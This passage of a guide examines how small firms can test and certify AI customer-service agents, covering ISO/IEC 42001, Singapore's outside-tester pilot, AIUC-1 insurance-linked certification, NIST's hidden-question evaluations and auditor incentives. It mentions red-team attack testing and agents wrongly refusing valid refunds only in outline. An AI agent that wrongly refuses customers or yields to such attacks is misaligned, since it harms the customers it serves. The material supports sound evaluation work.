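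The act's rule on testing is stricter than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. Before release, providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Providers choose these themselves, but must do so before testing. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so an integrator planning such an agent needs to confirm the date that now applies.

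The refund agent normally falls outside the act's high-risk rules, but the integrator's next project might not, for instance if a client wants an agent to screen job applicants. Providers of systems for most of the high-risk uses that the act lists, including recruitment, may assess those systems themselves. Deployers don't need a conformity assessment just because they use a high-risk system. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati overstate the requirement when they tell their audience that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment.

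For most small integrators, contracts and ordinary consumer law will matter more than these provisions. A client can make ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework a condition of the contract, which makes a voluntary document binding. The file would also help the shop show the CMA that it had prepared its agent properly, but the shop would still have to pay a customer whom the agent had wrongly refused.

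### Process or paperwork

The strongest argument for a process standard is that test results go out of date. The refund agent's 92 passes apply to one version of the model and the prompt. A working process defines what the firm does when either changes, who must approve the new version and how the firm learns from a failure. AIQI Consortium reports that no widely adopted standard fully covers keeping performance consistent when a firm retrains a model or changes the underlying technology, so the firm needs its own procedure.

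A universal pass mark would also make little sense. The shop's calculation gave 90% for routine questions and 99% for valid refund requests, and a clinic or a bank would get different numbers. *ISO/IEC 42001* by Danish Standards, Denmark's standards body, presents the standard's generality as a strength, because a standard that doesn't go into the details of specific applications can be useful to any business. *ISO/IEC 42001 and EU AI Act* by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, says the law defines what firms must achieve and the standard describes how to run the work.

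Meeting even the minimum requirements would improve on what some firms do now. Seven of the 27 young companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products, and they would have to write some down to pass an honest audit of A.6.2.4.

The criticism that certificates reward paperwork still has some merit. A firm may be able to get one before it is fully operating, and poor criteria can satisfy the controls if the documents agree with each other. ISO-Docs reports that the biggest delays in certification usually come from missing documents, not from technical problems with AI. ISO-Docs sells documents, so it is likely to notice missing ones, but its report is consistent with a process in which complete records help a firm more than good tests do.

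Certification also takes time that a small firm could use for testing. In the earlier illustration, it took 37 working days, enough for the integrator to write several hundred new scenarios or have people label thousands of conversations. The shop's customers may be worse off if certification replaces that work, but they will probably be better off if it leads the firm to test agents it would otherwise have released because they seemed good.

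There seems to be no published comparison of how often agents from certified and uncertified firms fail. Without one, a certificate is reasonable evidence that a supplier is organised but weak evidence about any particular agent. The lack of a certificate is even weaker evidence, because certification is expensive for a firm of six people.

The integrator can use the documents without seeking certification. NIST's are free, and the items on realistic tests, outside assessors and unmeasured risks would fit on a one-page checklist. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* contrasts the ISO and NIST frameworks with more technical standards such as AIUC-1, which suggests that some buyers already want evidence about the agent as well as the firm. A shop that receives a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can ask for evidence about the agent straight away. If the certificate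 covers the agent, the supplier should already have the impact assessment, the release criteria and the signed release record, so sending copies would take little effort.

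## Independent tests, certificates and insurance for agents

Several organisations now arrange tests of the AI system itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not include. In Singapore, a public body pairs firms with outside testers. An American company certifies agents and sells insurance for them, and NIST has started testing models on questions their developers haven't seen. How useful these tests are to a small firm depends on who chose them, who paid for them and what is published.

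### Singapore's outside testers

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, began pairing organisations that had built or deployed generative AI with specialist testers. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications and 16 testing firms. The tester had to be a separate organisation and test the whole application, so a review of the firm's processes or a test of the underlying model didn't count.

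Almost all of these firms had decided to release before the test. Nine applications were in full production, seven were in use by a limited group, and one was still in testing. Only three of the applications used a language model to direct an agent's workflow.

Each deploying firm decided which risks mattered most, and the testers examined some of them. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. At €80 an hour, 50 to 100 hours of testing would add €4,000 to €8,000 to the cost of a €10,000 refund agent. The most common difficulty was finding or creating suitable test data, reported for 13 of the 17 applications.

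The closest case to the refund agent is a customer service chatbot from Fourtitude.ai, an integrator whose clients include utilities and government agencies. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), Fourtitude.ai had three priorities: respect for racial, cultural and religious sensitivities, accuracy, and ease of use, but the pilot tested only the first. Fourtitude.ai supplied 68 starting prompts, and the testing firm AIDX applied ten attack methods to them to produce 680 more. The process took about three weeks.

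The public can read how AIDX ran the test but can't see how well the chatbot performed, because the published chart is a "disguised illustration" of the results. AIDX also planned to delete the test data and results at the end of the project, which would protect the client's data but prevent anyone from regrading the answers later.

Some of the other projects used methods that the shop could copy. Changi Airport's testers measured false refusals, the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. At Changi General Hospital, the tester checked both the facts that a model had extracted from medical reports and its final recommendation. The shop could similarly check the delivery date that the refund agent used before checking the agent's decision.

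An outside tester's statistics still need checking. In a guest article in the pilot report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. If each prompt independently has a 0.01% chance of failing, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

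A permanent programme followed the pilot. Under the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results stay confidential between the firm and its tester, and participants publish limited details of how they ran the test. The foundation introduces firms to testers for free, but testers may charge for their work. It was working towards paying part of those fees, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. By May 2026 the total had reached 30 applications, including customer service chatbots and an accounting product that uses agents (AI Verify Foundation, 2026).

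A firm that can't afford a tester can still use guidance from Singapore's IMDA. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide, came out in January, and a second kit, for agents, followed in October. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the second kit covers an agent's tools, the information it accesses, the decisions it makes along the way and whether it respects its permissions. An integrator could use it to design a test that catches an agent skipping an identity check even when the final payment is correct.

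### A certificate linked to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is an American start-up that wants insurance to lead to better testing, as it did for cars and electrical appliances. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," Rune Kvist, who runs AIUC, told Fortune (2025).

AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and accountability. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service, an auditor reviews the firm's operational controls once a year, and technical testing takes place at least every quarter. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, says that the auditor examines the live system's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave before it can be certified.

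When the voice AI company ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its agents through AIUC-1, certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Such testing is much closer to a test of the refund agent than an audit of the integrator's management would be, but it can miss ordinary mistakes. An agent that resisted 5,000 independent attacks would probably have a failure rate below 0.06% on attacks of that kind, yet it could still count the returns period from the wrong date for every customer. If the 5,000 attacks were variations on 50 basic tricks, they would also give much less information about how the agent would handle a new trick.

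For a six-person firm, the preparation may be harder than the test. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that certification could take five to ten weeks for an organisation that already has AI governance. The refund agent's builder would first have to create much of that governance, then pay for repeated testing. The firm should ask for a quote covering the whole first year, since a price for the initial audit alone could be misleading.

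In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body, announced a joint certification. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The accountants have long experience of auditing, but their involvement doesn't settle who should choose and pay the auditor.

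### What an insurance policy may leave out

A firm's existing insurance may not cover an agent. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that conventional policies weren't designed for agents and that disputes may already be forming.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, so the exclusions would matter more if an agent gave a customer dangerous advice about repairing a kettle than if it refused a refund. A client's losses from an integrator's poor work usually fall under professional liability insurance, which may have its own exclusions.

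Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. Under a policy like this, the insurer may judge a later claim against the pass rate from the original test. If an integrator left out failures to raise that pass rate, the insurer could refuse to pay, because a serious misstatement in an application can invalidate the cover.

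Insurance also does little about small losses. Suppose the shop's policy has an excess of €1,000 per claim, so the shop pays the first €1,000 itself. A wrongly refused refund of €40 is too small for a claim, so the insurer has little reason to demand a test for wrong refusals.

Before launch, the integrator and the shop should each ask their insurer whether the policy excludes AI, whether it covers customers' financial losses and whether changing the model affects the cover.

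### NIST's hidden questions

In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers can't see in advance. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, this reduces the risk that the test questions were in a model's training data. Developers submit models voluntarily. Researchers and other experts can contribute datasets, and NIST then tests leading models on them.

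NIST's programme can't yet help someone choose a refund agent. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it is starting with models that interpret images and text in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST plans four phases and may add language tasks and other types of AI later. It warns against treating the early scores as predictions of performance in all real-world uses, and publishing a score doesn't mean NIST endorses the model.

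Even a language test could only help the integrator choose between models, and the shop would still need a test of the finished agent.

The three schemes compare as follows:

| | Singapore's sandbox | AIUC-1 | NIST's AITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The firm and its tester | AIUC | NIST and the data providers |
| Who pays | The firm, possibly with a subsidy | The firm that wants the certificate | NIST provides the testing infrastructure |
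| What the testers run | Tests of the whole application | A review of code and logs, and thousands of attacks | Hidden tasks for a model |
| How often | Once per project | Controls yearly, technical tests at least quarterly | In phases, as the programme grows |
| What the public sees | A case study without the results | The certificate | Model scores |
| Likely burden on a small firm | Often 50–100 hours of work between both sides | An auditor's fee, preparation and repeated tests | None, unless it submits a model |

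### When the firm pays its own tester

In Singapore's sandbox, firms choose their tester after commercial discussions, so a tester that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The AI Verify Foundation now accredits testers, and it accredited the first five in October. The criteria in its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* include technical competence, track record and financial health, but they don't require anyone other than the tested firm to choose or pay the tester.

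BSI, which sells assurance itself, raises a similar concern about Britain, where hundreds of firms offer AI assurance and many of them are also AI developers. In the United States, the security specialist Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

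Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC's founders reject the comparison with rating agencies, arguing that losses from insured agents reduce AIUC's own commissions. This is a real difference, and it gives AIUC a good reason to look for failures that could lead to large claims. AIUC has much less reason to look for wrong refusals worth €40, or for faults in certified agents whose owners never buy the insurance.

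The best evidence on what happens when firms pay their own inspectors comes from pollution control in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat, which required them to have outside environmental audits. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor.

The researchers worked with the state regulator to assign about half of the plants to a new system by lottery. In the new system:

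1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors could earn more by reporting accurately.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), while repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants' average emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop coming from the worst polluters.

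The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The new fee also covered the cost of a proper audit, which the old market price often didn't. A client that copied only the random assignment and paid too little might still get poor work.

### What carries over to agents

The incentive to please a paying client probably affects agent testers too, though nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on them. The obvious change is for the shop to choose and pay the tester, even if it then negotiates a lower price with the integrator. A body with a pool of accredited testers, such as Singapore's, could go further by assigning testers at random and fixing their fee.

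Repeat checks are easier for agents than for factories. The Gujarat researchers had to send someone back to measure again because smoke disperses, but the shop can regrade a sample of the integrator's 92 passes at any time because the transcripts don't change. If nine of the passes were wrong, regrading 20 at random would give the shop about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

Honest testing solves less of the problem for agents than it did for pollution. The law set a limit for each pollutant, and the auditors had instruments to measure the amount. A refund agent's score depends on which customers the tester simulates, so even an honest tester can report a misleading score. Testers also have less agreed guidance for agents than for models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which governments wrote to help outside evaluators,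 leaves tests of agents to other documents. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants in Singapore's pilot asked for standards that would lead two testers to the same result for the same system.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant for polluting, while the shop can usually only withhold payment, demand repairs or end the contract. The shop isn't a neutral payer, since wrong refusals can save it money. A tester that wants to please the shop might look harder for payments to strangers than for wrong refusals.

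### Cheaper forms of independence

The shop can get some of these benefits without a certificate or a specialist testing firm.

The shop could write 120 secret test cases and draw 30 at random for each release. Each batch works only once, because the integrator can usually read the cases in the agent's logs afterwards, so the full set would last for four releases. Writing it would take about 30 hours, at 15 minutes a case.

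The shop could hire a second integrator for two days, at €400 a day, to try to break the agent. The second integrator might exaggerate the faults to win the contract. That is less dangerous than hiding faults, because the shop can read the transcript of every reported failure and judge for itself. The fee should be fixed, so that the tester doesn't earn more by finding more faults. Two integrators that regularly test each other's agents might also be too lenient with each other. A second tester can also improve the first one's methods, as Singapore AISI found when it and a partner independently tested agents for data leaks.

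A trade association could run a shared test suite for its members. If 40 shops each paid €500 a year, the €20,000 would buy 50 days of work at €400 a day. The association could spend 40 of those days on a one-day test for each shop and ten on writing new cases and regrading a sample. It could also assign the testers at random and pay them from the common fund, which would come closest to the system in Gujarat. Shops might prefer cases about fraud to cases about wrong refusals, so a consumer organisation should write some of the cases.

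**Spot checks of real conversations.** Reading 50 conversations a month would take about four hours. But if the agent wrongly refuses 30 refunds in 1,000 conversations, a random 50 will contain only one or two of them on average, and about a fifth of the time will contain none. The shop can catch more by reading 25 conversations at random and 25 that ended in a refusal. If the agent refuses 120 requests in total, the second group will contain about six wrong refusals. The shop has to choose the conversations itself, and it should repay any customer it finds the agent has wronged.

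Spot checks catch mistakes only after they have affected customers, so they can't replace a test before release. For most small firms, a batch of secret test cases before launch and monthly spot checks afterwards are probably the best value.

### Objections to outside testing

Small firms' most likely objection is cost. After the pilot, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing for those without deep expertise or large security budgets. But if an agent can pay out money or turn customers away, the cheaper checks cost little enough that price is a weak reason to skip testing altogether.

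Confidentiality is a more practical problem, and it caused difficulties in five of the pilot's 17 projects. An integrator may not want a competitor to read its prompt, but a tester can learn a lot without it by acting as a customer in a test shop with invented orders. The tester also needs the record of the agent's tool calls, which the integrator can share from the test shop without revealing the prompt or any personal data. The shop needs to see the results but doesn't have to publish them.

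Generic tests can easily miss the client's own policy. The AI Verify Foundation's pilot therefore used standard benchmarks only for general risks, such as harmful content, and mostly built specific tests for the rest. The shop can likewise accept an outside security test as evidence about attacks and write its own test cases about returns. A certificate would then reduce the shop's testing, but it shouldn't replace the returns cases.

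A certificate can also remain in force after the integrator changes the version that the auditor tested. The AI Verify Foundation warns that an accredited firm's assessment doesn't cover later changes. Quarterly tests shorten the gap, but if the integrator changes the model at a random point in the quarter, the new version will run for six or seven weeks on average before the next test. At 1,000 conversations a month, that is about 1,500 conversations. The certificate or test report should therefore identify the exact version tested, as the release record does. The contract can require the integrator to tell the shop before changing any part of that version, so that the shop can run its next batch of secret cases before the new one goes live.
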